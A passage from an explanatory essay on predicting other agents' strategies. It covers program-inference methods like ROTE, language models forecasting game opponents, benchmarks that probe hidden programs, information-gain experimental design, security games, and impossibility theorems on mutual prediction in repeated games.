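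The ten human players each acted out the ten scripts from a description. People following a routine are easier to predict than people who do as they like, but ROTE was still wrong about two thirds of the players' actions.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 25 people to predict the players' next five actions after the same 20 steps. ROTE was about as accurate as these people on the next action, even though they had first watched three other examples of the agent's behaviour. ROTE did better on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People did much better when the player was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Moving the blocks requires a plan, so it helps to see what the player is trying to achieve. That explanation doesn't fit the clockwise patrol. Jha and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model might close the gap between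 ROTE and people.

Another test moved a scripted agent to a different grid after 20 observed steps. ROTE kept the same programs and weights. Its forecasts were less accurate than in the original grid but better than those of every other method. A program such as "follow the walls" can work in a room of any shape because it doesn't depend on a fixed sequence of left and right turns.

Jha and colleagues also tried ROTE in a household simulator, where the agents were language models doing chores and ROTE started afresh with new programs. It predicted which of 19 tools an agent would use next with 54% accuracy, compared with 33% for asking a language model directly. A full forecast would also have to predict which object the agent would use the tool on.

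### Forecasting without a goal

Like any strategy, a program links situations to actions and doesn't have to represent what the agent wants. In one program that ROTE generated for the grid, the agent interacts with a block if it is standing on one with empty hands, and otherwise makes a random legal move. The program doesn't describe an aim. "Follow the walls clockwise" could describe a guard looking for intruders or a machine cleaning the skirting boards, and the forecaster can predict which corner the agent will reach next without knowing which of the two it is.

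The difference can matter once the surroundings change. One of Jha and colleagues' scripted agents visited the four corners in clockwise order but tried to avoid touching coloured blocks. In a room with no blocks near the walls, this agent and a simple wall-follower could make the same moves. Watching 20 such steps would give a forecaster no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. If somebody then put a red block by the wall, the first agent would step around it and the second would walk over it.

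A program can include a goal when the evidence supports one. Several of the scripts used a route-planning method to reach a block, and a language model could write a candidate that did the same. Programs can also describe habits that no sensible goal would explain, so they are a broader class of hypotheses than goals with a fixed planner. But many more programs than goals fit any short record, so the forecast depends heavily on which ones the language model writes. A forecaster can reduce this ambiguity by provoking informative behaviour. In *RevengeBench* (2026), the learner does this by writing opponents for the unknown program to play against.

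### Can a language model infer an opponent by itself?

In ROTE, the language model only suggests programs, and a separate calculation weighs them against the evidence. A simpler approach is to show a strong language model the history of play and let it infer the opponent's strategy. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

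The opponents were computer programs with known rules for learning. The simplest of the learners estimated how often the other player chose each place. More sophisticated ones assumed that the other player was learning too, and tried to predict what it had learned. Because the researchers could look inside these programs, they knew two numbers that are normally hidden:

- the exact probability that the opponent would choose each place next
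- the probability that the opponent gave to each of the other player's possible choices, which Xie and colleagues call its belief

They could therefore score a language model separately on its winnings, its forecasts of the opponent's action and its reports of the opponent's belief.

Much of the study used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that is no longer the company's newest. It read the histories of 24 recorded matches without being told what kind of opponent it faced. When asked only for the probability of the opponent's next action, it had a root mean square error (a typical error that gives large misses more weight) of about 25 percentage points. When it also had to report the opponent's belief, the error was 24 points, a difference well within what chance could produce.

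The belief reports themselves were typically off by 16 points, whereas answering 50% every time would have been off by only 11. The histories did contain more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from them. Using the same histories, a predictor trained on other matches of this kind made action forecasts that were typically off by 14 points. It had experience with these opponents, much as ToMnet had with its populations of agents.

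Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief at 54 moments in six matches. Its typical error in forecasting the next action fell to 12 points, from 21 when it used its own estimate of the belief. It chose the best action 96% of the time, up from 67%. It chose much worse when given beliefs taken from other matches, which shows that the correct content mattered.

Knowing what the opponent expects makes the task much easier. Suppose GPT-5.4 is the seeker and learns that the hider expects it to look on the left with 70% probability. The hider will then probably go right, so GPT-5.4 should look there. That takes one step of reasoning, and a simple rule could do it just as well. Working out the opponent's expectations from past moves is harder, and GPT-5.4 didn't do it reliably.

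A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the same difficulty after Xie and colleagues trained it to forecast these opponents. Its typical error was 11 points when they told it the opponent's type and settings, and 23 points when they didn't. They then trained it further, leaving out this information half the time. Its forecasts from history alone improved for the two more sophisticated types of learner but got worse for the simplest one.

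### Winning with an inaccurate model

Suppose the hider goes left 60% of the time. A seeker who knows this looks left every time and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round on average. A seeker who is 99% sure that the hider will go left also looks left every time and gets the same average score. Any forecast above 50% leads to the same choice, so we can't tell from the score whether a forecast is accurate or 39 percentage points too high.

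A small error in the forecast can also lead to the wrong choice. If the true probability is 51% and the seeker thinks it is 49%, she looks in the wrong place. This lowers her expected score by only 0.04 points per round. Her winnings therefore depend on which side of 50% her forecast falls and on how lopsided the hider's play is, and we can learn little else about the forecast from them.

Xie and colleagues found that a model can win more without forecasting well. Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its winnings in both roles against a sophisticated learner, but its action forecasts on recorded matches were still less accurate than always answering 50%. In a separate experiment, a round of training raised a model's average score as seeker from −13.7 to −4.3 per match, while its accuracy in predicting the opponent's moves fell from 70% to 60%. That result is based on only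 six matches, so the size of the change is uncertain.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a team including Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube had a fairly small reasoning model play 30 rounds against each of five types of opponent without telling it which one it faced. When the opponent chose at random, the model identified it correctly only 26% of the time, yet gave the best action, defecting, an average probability of 87%. Defecting is also the best reply to an opponent that always defects or always cooperates, so the model can confuse these opponents and still choose the best action.

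Confusing tit-for-tat with always-defect does matter, because tit-for-tat will return to cooperation if the other player does. The model misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds. It saw only the last ten rounds of play, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the two strategies look identical. But the model also made avoidable mistakes. In 95% of the rounds where it misidentified tit-for-tat, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

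Poor play doesn't prove that a language model lacks information about its opponent either. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple predictors to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of three openly available language models. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. Acting optimally on the readings would have increased winnings in about 95% of games. But in the test on an opponent's fixed strategy, a predictor trained only on the visible moves did nearly as well, so the readings there may reflect little more than a count of those moves.

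A tester can check whether a player has an accurate model of its opponent by asking the player for probabilities of the opponent's moves and scoring them. The tester can also choose situations where different models of the opponent imply different best actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a random opponent is a poor choice for this because a player who always defects does well without any model. Tit-for-tat is a better choice, as long as the history includes a round in which it answered cooperation with cooperation.

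## How much does it help to choose what to observe?

An observation helps only if the remaining hypotheses give it different probabilities, so a forecaster who can influence what happens next should look for situations where their predictions differ. Suppose we want to know whether a stranger is playing always-cooperate or tit-for-tat. Cooperating with her for a thousand rounds won't help, because both strategies would cooperate in return. If we then defect once, we will learn more from her next move than from all the previous ones. If the two strategies are equally likely at the start and she makes errors 10% of the time, that move raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 90%. After seeing her respond to ten defections, we would favour the wrong strategy only about one time in 7,000.

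### Expected information gain

Statisticians have a measure for this, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It starts from the entropy *H* of the forecaster's beliefs, the measure of spread behind Wolpert's prior, here with base-2 logarithms so that the units are bits. Two equally likely strategies have an entropy of 1 bit, and at 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is the average amount by which an observation will reduce the entropy. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give a general definition, which for our purposes becomes

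EIG(a) = H(prior) − Σ P(m | a) H(posterior after m),

where *a* is what we do and the sum runs over the moves *m* that the stranger might make in reply.

| What we do | Chance of C under always-cooperate | Chance of C under tit-for-tat | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Defect | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

If we cooperate, the posterior for each strategy stays at 50% whatever she plays, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If we defect, either reply leaves one strategy at 90% and the other at 10%, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

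A move can be hard to predict without being informative. If both candidate strategies chose by tossing a coin, seeing the move would not help us tell them apart. If one cooperates 90% of the time and the other tosses a coin, the expected gain is only 0.15 bits. The gain also shrinks as we become more confident. Once one strategy has reached 90% probability, a second defection is worth 0.21 bits. Rainforth and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the expected gain after each observation, which usually works better than fixing the whole series of observations in advance.

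But looking only one reply ahead can miss a good probe. Suppose the candidates are tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and we have always cooperated. If we cooperate again, both call for C next, and if we defect, both call for D, so the expected gain is 0 bits either way. But if we defect and then cooperate, tit-for-tat calls for C in the round after that and grim trigger calls for D, so observing that move has an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

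El-Gamal and Palfrey (1996), in *Economical experiments*, proposed that experimenters use the same calculation to choose the game itself. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, developed a faster version and tried it on a game from the earlier study. In this game, chance picks one of two states, and only player 1 learns which. Player 1 can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or go on, and then player 2 must choose left or right without knowing the state. The experimenter sets the largest prize and the probability of each state. Balietti and colleagues calculated how much the predictions of three models of behaviour would differ for 400 combinations of prize and probabilities.

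They also asked experts to suggest designs, but these were more expensive and less informative. A later version of the study, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types*, reports that the calculated design needed significantly less data to distinguish the models.

Of the three original models, equilibrium play described the data best, though not in every experiment. But a fourth model that the researchers added later, in which people repeat choices that have worked well, beat all three. The researchers could not have used their original calculation to find a game that would reveal this, because it only counts disagreements between the models on the list. A forecaster choosing probes has the same problem if the true strategy is not among the candidates.

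### Probing hidden programs

*RevengeBench*, from June 2026, tests how much probing helps when the hypotheses are whole computer programs. Its 75 hidden target programs play five games: a snake game, a territory game, poker, tank battles and fights between teams of robots. Language models wrote the programs for coding tournaments, and some are more than 400 lines long.

Twelve language models tried to reconstruct each target program from its behaviour. In each of five rounds, a model received records of the target playing 20 other programs. It could also write up to five opponents, run them against the target and study the results. It then revised its reconstruction.

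To score a reconstruction, the researchers put it in the same situations as the target and measured the distance between the two sets of actions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In the snake game any wrong direction counts as 1, while in poker a bet of 90 chips counts as close to a bet of 100. Relative to the baseline, a simple starter program, the learners closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the initial distance, counting each learner's best round. The newer GPT-5.5, with better agent software and more time to reason, closed 83%.

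The researchers repeated the test without probes for four of the models. They also tried a one-shot method similar to ROTE. The learner sees a single round of matches, writes five candidate programs independently, and submits the one that scores best on fit and brevity. The table gives the average remaining distance.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek v4 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
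| Watching and probing | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Watching only | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| One-shot selection | 0.23 | 0.28 | No valid programs | No valid programs |

Probing reduced DeepSeek's remaining distance by about a fifth and made little difference to the others. The learners attempted each program only once per method, and results vary between runs. Judging by repeated runs with Gemma, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.02 between two of these averages. GPT-5's gain of 0.013 may therefore be due to chance, while DeepSeek's gain of 0.052 was larger than that margin.

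Some learners designed better probes than others. GPT-5 wrote an opponent for the snake game that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that matches would last longer and the target would face more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. In the snake game, its average distance was 0.32 with probing and 0.21 without. Probing also used up steps that a learner could have spent improving its program, and some probes failed to run.

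Over five rounds, a learner that never probed still saw 100 matches, against opponents varied enough to bring out much of the target's behaviour. Learners could add at most 25 probes to this already rich record, so the small gains don't show that choosing observations is unimportant. The benchmark therefore tests the value of probing more than it tests learning from very few observations. Probes would probably help more if the learner had seen the target play only one opponent that brought out little of its behaviour.

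One-shot selection did worse overall, although it beat both other methods for GPT-5.4-mini in the robot game. The overall result is weak evidence against Bayesian selection itself, because the one-shot learners saw a fifth as many of the ordinary matches and could not correct their programs after seeing where they failed. With only five candidates, even the best could be poor.

The researchers also tested whether a reconstruction helps a player win. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, given the rules alone, the rules and the reconstructed program, or the rules and the target's real code. All five won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. GPT-5 gained little, because it found good counter-strategies by playing. Weaker models gained more, though part of that pattern is a statistical artifact, because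 a model that scores low by bad luck without the code looks both weaker and more improved by having it.

These 20 targets were the ones the learners had reconstructed most accurately, so the average reconstruction would probably help less. The test also compares having a model of the opponent with not having one, so it doesn't isolate what probing contributed.

### Three strategies, thousands of attacks

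When a forecaster can assume more about how an agent chooses, she can work out mathematically how many different situations she needs to observe. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) studies games between a defender and an attacker, such as rangers and a poacher. The rangers choose a patrol plan, which gives the probability of protecting each of *n* sites. The poacher knows these probabilities and picks a site to attack.

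Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the value of site *t* to the poacher changes in a straight line with the probability *x* that rangers protect it:

u_t(x) = w_t x + c_t.

They also assume that the poacher makes a logit response with a precision of 1. If *p_t* is the protection at site *t* and *P*(*t*) is the probability of an attack there, dividing the logit formula for site *t* by the one for site *n* and taking logarithms gives

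ln[P(t) / P(n)] = u_t(p_t) − u_n(p_n).

Each plan gives *n* − 1 equations like this, one for every site except the last. There are 2*n* unknowns, a *w* and a *c* for each site, but only differences in value affect the poacher's choices, so we can set one *c* to zero, leaving 2*n* − 1. Two plans give 2*n* − 2 equations, one too few. Three plans give 3*n* − 3, which is enough if there are two or more sites.

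For example, suppose there are two sites and the rangers try three plans.

| Protection in the north | Protection in the south | Share of attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 30% | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The logarithms of the attack ratios are about 1.4, −0.2 and 0. Setting *c* to zero for the south and solving the three equations gives values of 1 − 5x for the north and −3x for the south. The rangers can use these values to forecast attacks under a plan they have never tried. With 60% protection in the north and 20% in the south, about 20% of attacks should be in the north.

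This works because the table gives the exact attack probabilities, which the rangers would have to estimate from many attacks. If they saw 20 attacks under each plan, they would expect about 16, 9 and 10 in the north. But they would see 18 or more under the first plan about one time in five. With 18 instead of 16, the estimate of *w* for the north would change from about −5 to −7.7. "Three strategies" therefore means three patrol plans, each with many observed attacks.

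The theorem guarantees accurate estimates if the number of attacks observed under each plan is at least proportional to

log(n/δ) / [ρ(ενλ)²].

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated values, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability of an attack on any site. ν and λ measure how different the plans are. The protection of every site must differ by at least ν between any two plans, and λ is zero if the protection of some site always changes in fixed proportion to that of the reference site *n*. Halving ε, ν or λ quadruples the required number of attacks.

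In simulations with 8, 12 or 16 sites, the predicted attack probabilities were within about 0.02 of the true values once there were more than 2,000 attacks per plan, or 6,000 in total. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this realistic because rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. At a thousand a year, though, finding 6,000 snares would take six years, and the poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

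Choosing very different defender strategies also helped when the data came from real people and there was much less of it. In two sets of experiments, people attacked sites under five defender strategies, with 30 to 50 attacks recorded per game. The researchers fitted the model once to the three most different strategies and once to the three most similar. The model fitted to the most different strategies gave the observed attacks a higher likelihood in 19 of 22 games in one set and 7 of 8 in the other. The scores included the strategies used for fitting, so they only partly tested prediction.

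The poacher's inconsistency helps the rangers learn his preferences. A perfectly rational poacher would always attack the best site, and the rangers would learn little about the others until they changed the plan enough to make him switch. Earlier methods for rational attackers sometimes left valuable sites badly exposed to get this information. A poacher who makes logit responses attacks every site some of the time, and how often he attacks each one shows how he compares them. The rangers can learn this from any three sufficiently different plans, including ones that already seem good.

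All of this depends on the poacher knowing the plan, following the assumed formula and not changing his behaviour over time. Real records also show where rangers went on particular days, not the probabilities behind those patrols, so an analyst has to decide which patrols belong to the same plan, for instance by grouping a whole winter's patrols together.

### What a probe costs

The most obvious cost is lost payoff. Suppose ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma remain, mutual cooperation earns us £3 a round, and we care only about money. To keep the sums simple, assume the stranger makes no errors and nobody plans a last-round defection. If she is playing either always-cooperate or tit-for-tat, we can find out which by defecting once and cooperating in the next round. Against tit-for-tat, we then keep cooperating and end up with £29 instead of £30. Against always-cooperate, we can defect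 for the remaining eight rounds and end up with £48.

If she is playing either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, defecting once and then cooperating also identifies her strategy. We still end up with £29 against tit-for-tat, but only £12 against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. Cooperating was the best policy against both, so the information couldn't have improved our choices. Expected information gain doesn't distinguish this case from the earlier one, because it measures how much we learn regardless of whether we can use it.

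Probing can still improve results overall. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, found that a program that learned models of its rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did significantly better when it explored their behaviour.

Some probes add almost no extra work. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, simulated a robot that helped a person cook without knowing which of 30 recipes they were making. The robot favoured jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, which left the person to take the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. The recipes needed about 19 steps, and cooking took 0.7 more than necessary on average. A method that put more weight on information gain took 7.0 more, over a third of the recipe's length, and often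 fetched ingredients that nobody needed.

A probe can also provoke the other agent into reacting in ways that make the evidence less reliable. Ghose and colleagues' second task was a game of hide-and-seek in which the hider followed one of several secret routes but fled on seeing the seeker. A seeker that simply chased the hider kept making it flee, and the seeker's estimate of the route became inaccurate. With the researchers' method, the seeker showed itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverged, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In trials with real robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than the chasing seeker. However, one of the researchers controlled the hider and followed a prepared strategy, so the trials don't show how an ordinary person would react.

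Testing an agent can change its behaviour even after the test ends. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of attackers for ignoring how attackers adapt after successes and failures. If rangers leave a site exposed as an experiment and a poacher does well there, he may return after they restore the patrols. A player who notices the testing may also hide her strategy, as *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) says sophisticated players do. The programs in *RevengeBench* could do neither, since they stayed fixed however often a learner probed them. A person's replies to a probe may show only how she treats someone who is testing her.

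## Can strategic agents learn to predict one another?

When two players are each trying to forecast the other, either may change what she does once she works out what the other expects.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short argument that no forecasting method works against every opponent. Suppose an opponent plays Left or Right in each round, and a method uses the past moves to forecast the probability of Left. For any such method, there is a possible opponent who plays Left whenever the forecast is 50% or less and Right whenever it is higher, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

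For example, suppose the method adds one to the number of Lefts so far and divides by the number of past rounds plus two.

| Round | Forecast of Left | Opponent plays | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Left | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | Right | 67 |
| 3 | 50% | Left | 50 |
| 4 | 60% | Right | 60 |
| 5 | 50% | Left | 50 |
| 6 | 57% | Right | 57 |

This opponent alternates, and a better method would detect the pattern. But we can construct an opponent in the same way to defeat that method or any other, including Bayesian updating with any prior, no matter how much data the method has.

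The argument proves that such an opponent exists, but we may never meet her, since she would have to know the method or be able to reproduce its forecasts. Still, some games reward players for doing the opposite of what others expect. In the simplest version of matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Anna wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Anna if they don't. If Ben can forecast Anna's move, he will play the opposite, and Anna knows this. It is harder to say whether two players who are both forecasting and trying to win can learn to predict each other.

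### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that strategic agents can learn to predict one another if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that every player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. In their model, players repeat a game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses a strategy that maximises her expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight. When the condition holds, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

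A forecast is accurate here if it gives the right probabilities. If Ben tosses a fair coin each round, Anna only has to learn that heads has a 50% chance.

Anna can learn Ben's strategy while he is still learning about hers. This is possible because a strategy gives an action for every possible history, so it already includes how Ben responds to what he learns. For example, "do the opposite of whatever Anna has done most often" is one fixed strategy, even though it produces different actions at different times.

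Once forecasts are accurate, each player best responds to what the others will do, which is nearly the definition of an equilibrium. But players can still be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. Two people who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may never find out whether the other would have punished a defection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore restates the result in two steps. Players first reach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each plays well given beliefs that fit what she sees. A result by Kalai and Lehrer then connects this to an ordinary approximate equilibrium.

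Albrecht and colleagues' theorem has a similar condition, which they met in their experiments by putting the true strategy on the list. Two players learning about each other have no researcher to do this for them, so the condition holds only if each player's strategy, which is a best response to her own beliefs, is one the other player considered possible.

### Why a best response may not be on the list

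Nachbar shows how this can fail with a list of just three strategies. Suppose Anna and Ben each believe that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin, and give each possibility some probability. If either of them used one of these strategies, the other would learn to predict it.

But none of the three strategies is a best response to these beliefs. Anna expects to learn something about Ben, and a good strategy must use what she learns. One best response for her is to copy Ben's first move in every later round. The corresponding best response for Ben is to play the opposite of Anna's first move in every later round.

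Suppose Anna opens with heads and Ben with tails. From round 2 on, both play tails and Anna wins every time. After round 2, Ben has seen Anna play both heads and tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". The only other strategy he considers possible is tossing a fair coin, so he is certain that she is doing that. Even 20 tails in a row, which a fair coin would produce only about one time in a million, wouldn't change his mind. He thinks heads and tails are equally good against a coin, so he has no reason to switch from tails.

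Both lists included the equilibrium strategy, tossing a fair coin, from the start. But if Anna gives a 1% chance to "Ben always plays heads" and 99% to a fair coin, she expects to earn 0.01 per round by playing heads and nothing by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin is optimal for her only if her beliefs give her no reason to favour either side, and it stays optimal only if that remains true as she learns.

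An obvious remedy is to add "copy the first move" and its mirror image to the lists. Then a best response has to be able to detect and exploit those strategies too, which makes it more complicated again. Nachbar's main theorem shows that the same problem arises for a very wide range of lists, which he calls neutral. A neutral way of drawing up the lists meets five conditions:

- The lists don't depend on the payoffs.
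- The same criteria apply to both players, and no action gets special treatment because of its name.
- If a strategy is on a list, so are its trivial variants, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads.
- Giving a player more actions doesn't remove strategies from her list.
- For every strategy that randomises, the list has at least one version that doesn't, and that always picks an action the original might have picked.

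Examples of neutral sets are all strategies that ignore the past, all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds, and all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. The conditions are meant to exclude lists that assume the answer. If each list contained only one strategy and the two strategies formed an equilibrium, both players would predict and respond perfectly, but they would have had to coordinate before the game began.

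Nachbar proves that for any neutral lists, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on the lists and also find a best response on them. This holds when players care little enough about the future and neither has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. It holds however patient the players are in some games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and games like the one in which two manufacturers prefer different standards. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better in a single round.

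The proof starts with any strategy on Anna's list that doesn't randomise. Because the lists are neutral, Ben's list includes a strategy for working out each of her moves and playing the other side, so she loses every round against it. If she could learn to predict this, she would stop following her own strategy, so it wasn't a best response to her beliefs. A randomising strategy can be a best response only if all its non-randomising versions are too. At least one of those is on her list, so by the same argument the randomising strategy isn't a best response either.

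The theorem shows that open-mindedness about the other player is not enough to guarantee successful prediction. Nachbar adds that prediction need not fail in practice, or even be likely to. Players may still predict each other if their beliefs happen to fit together, but something other than learning within the game must then explain why their beliefs fit.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) avoids the problem by giving all the players access to the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Bayesian players who share one have a grain of truth, and they reach equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to them because their class of strategies need not include the non-randomising best responses. The result shows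 that the obstacle isn't a logical contradiction, although two strangers playing with coins don't have a shared oracle.

### Ice cream and milkshakes

Nachbar's theorem depends on which lists count as reasonable. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reach a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' priors or assuming that they use Bayes' rule. Foster and Young change the prizes in matching pennies to snacks.

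| | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays heads | Ben buys Anna an ice cream cone | Anna buys Ben a Coke |
| Anna plays tails | Anna buys Ben a bag of crisps | Ben buys Anna a milkshake |

They play once a day. Each knows their own tastes, which never change, but not the other's. To keep the example simple, suppose at first that neither thinks beyond the current day.

Ben has alternated for ten days, ending with heads. Anna therefore expects tails and plays tails. But if Ben is good at forecasting, he knows she will do this and plays heads, so her forecast is wrong. For any pair of definite choices, one player would want to switch if both forecasts were right. So both can forecast well only if at least one of them is randomising and the other knows the probabilities.

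A rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same to him. Let *p* be the probability that Ben gives to Anna playing heads. If he plays heads, he gets the crisps with probability 1 − *p* and pays for the cone with probability *p*. If he plays tails, he gets the Coke with probability *p* and pays for the milkshake with probability 1 − *p*. The two actions are equally good only if

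p × (Coke + cone) = (1 − p) × (crisps + milkshake),

where "Coke" and "crisps" stand for how much he enjoys them, and "cone" and "milkshake" for how much he minds paying for them. In Foster and Young's example, the first ten days lead Ben to set *p* at 12.7%. He is then indifferent only if the Coke and the cone together matter to him exactly 873/127 times as much as the crisps and the milkshake, or about 6.87 times.

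If Ben's tastes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they match that ratio exactly is zero. Playing for longer doesn't change this, because by any given day there are only finitely many possible histories, each leading Ben to a single forecast, and so only finitely many ratios to match. He also can't adjust the forecast to suit his tastes, because his liking for Coke is no evidence about what Anna will do.

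So Ben always has a definite best choice, and by the same reasoning so does Anna. But two definite choices can't both be best responses to accurate forecasts, so every day at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

Players who think ahead are harder to analyse because they might accept a loss now for a gain later. The general theorem covers them, starting from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, as in matching pennies. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins. Both players know how these amounts were drawn, but each sees only their own. The players are perfectly rational and may care about the future to any degree short of valuing all rounds equally. They may use any forecasting rule based only on the moves they have observed. If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least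 one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

In rough outline, the proof for patient players assumes that both forecast well. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so neither can expect to come out far ahead. Neither can therefore play one side almost every time, because the other would foresee it and profit. So both must randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

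This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their condition fails here. In an example from Foster and Young, Anna and Ben are each certain that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. But after almost any history, each will prefer one side and play it for certain, so both are wrong about the other.

By Foster and Young's standard, a player has learned to predict if the average squared error of her forecasts shrinks to zero. Occasional bad forecasts don't count against her, but the standard is still very strict because it measures error against what the opponent intends to do. If Ben is certain to play heads, a forecast of 50% is wrong by 50 points. The theorem rules out knowing what Ben in particular will do, but it doesn't rule out getting the proportions right across many people who have played like him so far.

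The result also depends on perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player who prefers heads by a thousandth of a penny must play heads for certain, whereas a player using a logit response would play heads and tails with almost equal probability. *Learning with Hazy Beliefs* instead adds a slight random component to the players' beliefs. Rational players with such beliefs learn to play arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite game. A little noise can therefore make two players more predictable to each other, because it lets them randomise without being exactly indifferent.

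### What an outside observer can predict

Foster and Young note that their result concerns the players' own forecasts. An observer may still see regular behaviour on average. The usual example is fictitious play, a model in which each player counts the other's past moves and plays a best response to their proportions.

Suppose Anna and Ben play ordinary matching pennies this way. They have no past rounds to count at first, so Anna starts as though she had seen Ben play heads 1.5 times and tails twice, and Ben starts as though he had seen Anna play heads twice and tails 1.5 times. Anna then plays tails for 3 rounds, heads for 7 and tails for 11. The runs keep getting longer, but over a long enough period heads and tails each come up half the time, as in equilibrium.

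Neither player ever chooses at random. In the 20 rounds from round 2 to round 21, an observer who guesses that Anna will repeat her last move is right 18 times, while Ben's counts point to the right move only 12 times. Ben misses the pattern because his method assumes that the order of the moves doesn't matter. Nachbar notes that in some other games, fictitious play produces cycles that are obvious to an analyst but that the players never detect.

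Ben could start looking for runs, but then he would play differently, Anna's counts would change, and the runs would break up. The observer's forecast works partly because nobody acts on it. The neural networks that Kolumbus and Noti trained had the same advantage, because they forecast moves from old records and the players could not respond. A participant who used those forecasts to win money would give her opponent a reason to play differently.

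Regular averages can also mislead an observer. Suppose two people each get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and each counts the other's past moves to decide what to do next. They can start on opposite sides and keep switching at the same time, so that they never match. Each still chooses left half the time, as in the equilibrium where both toss coins and match half the time. An observer needs to record the pairs of moves as well as each player's totals.

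### Games in which players want to be predictable

Many games, unlike matching pennies, don't reward players for being unpredictable. Nachbar requires that players be able to learn any pair of strategies on the lists. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that they only need to be able to learn to predict the play that results when both choose well.

In the example of the two manufacturers, if player 1 always picks standard A, her opponent harms her most by always picking B. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent like this, whom Norman calls her "evil twin". But the twin gets nothing either, and he could get 1 by switching to A. Two players who predicted each other and chose well would never stay in this situation, so it doesn't matter whether player 1 could have learned to predict the twin.

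In matching pennies the twin wins every round, so a clever opponent would want to play as the twin does. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" and gives a test for the games in which he is a threat. The test compares two payoffs for each player. The first is the most she can get from a definite action if the opponent then gives his best response, or the one that is worst for her if he has several. The second is the average payoff she can guarantee herself, randomising if necessary. A game fails the test if the first payoff is lower than the second for both players.

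| Game | Definite action, after the opponent's best response | Payoff she can guarantee on average |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | −1 | 0 |
| Matching game with the 320-cent prize (Row) | 40 cents | 75 cents |
| Choice of standards (player 1) | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | £1 | £1 |

The top three games fail, and for these Norman proves a version of Nachbar's result when players are impatient enough. The bottom two games pass, as do coordination games in general.

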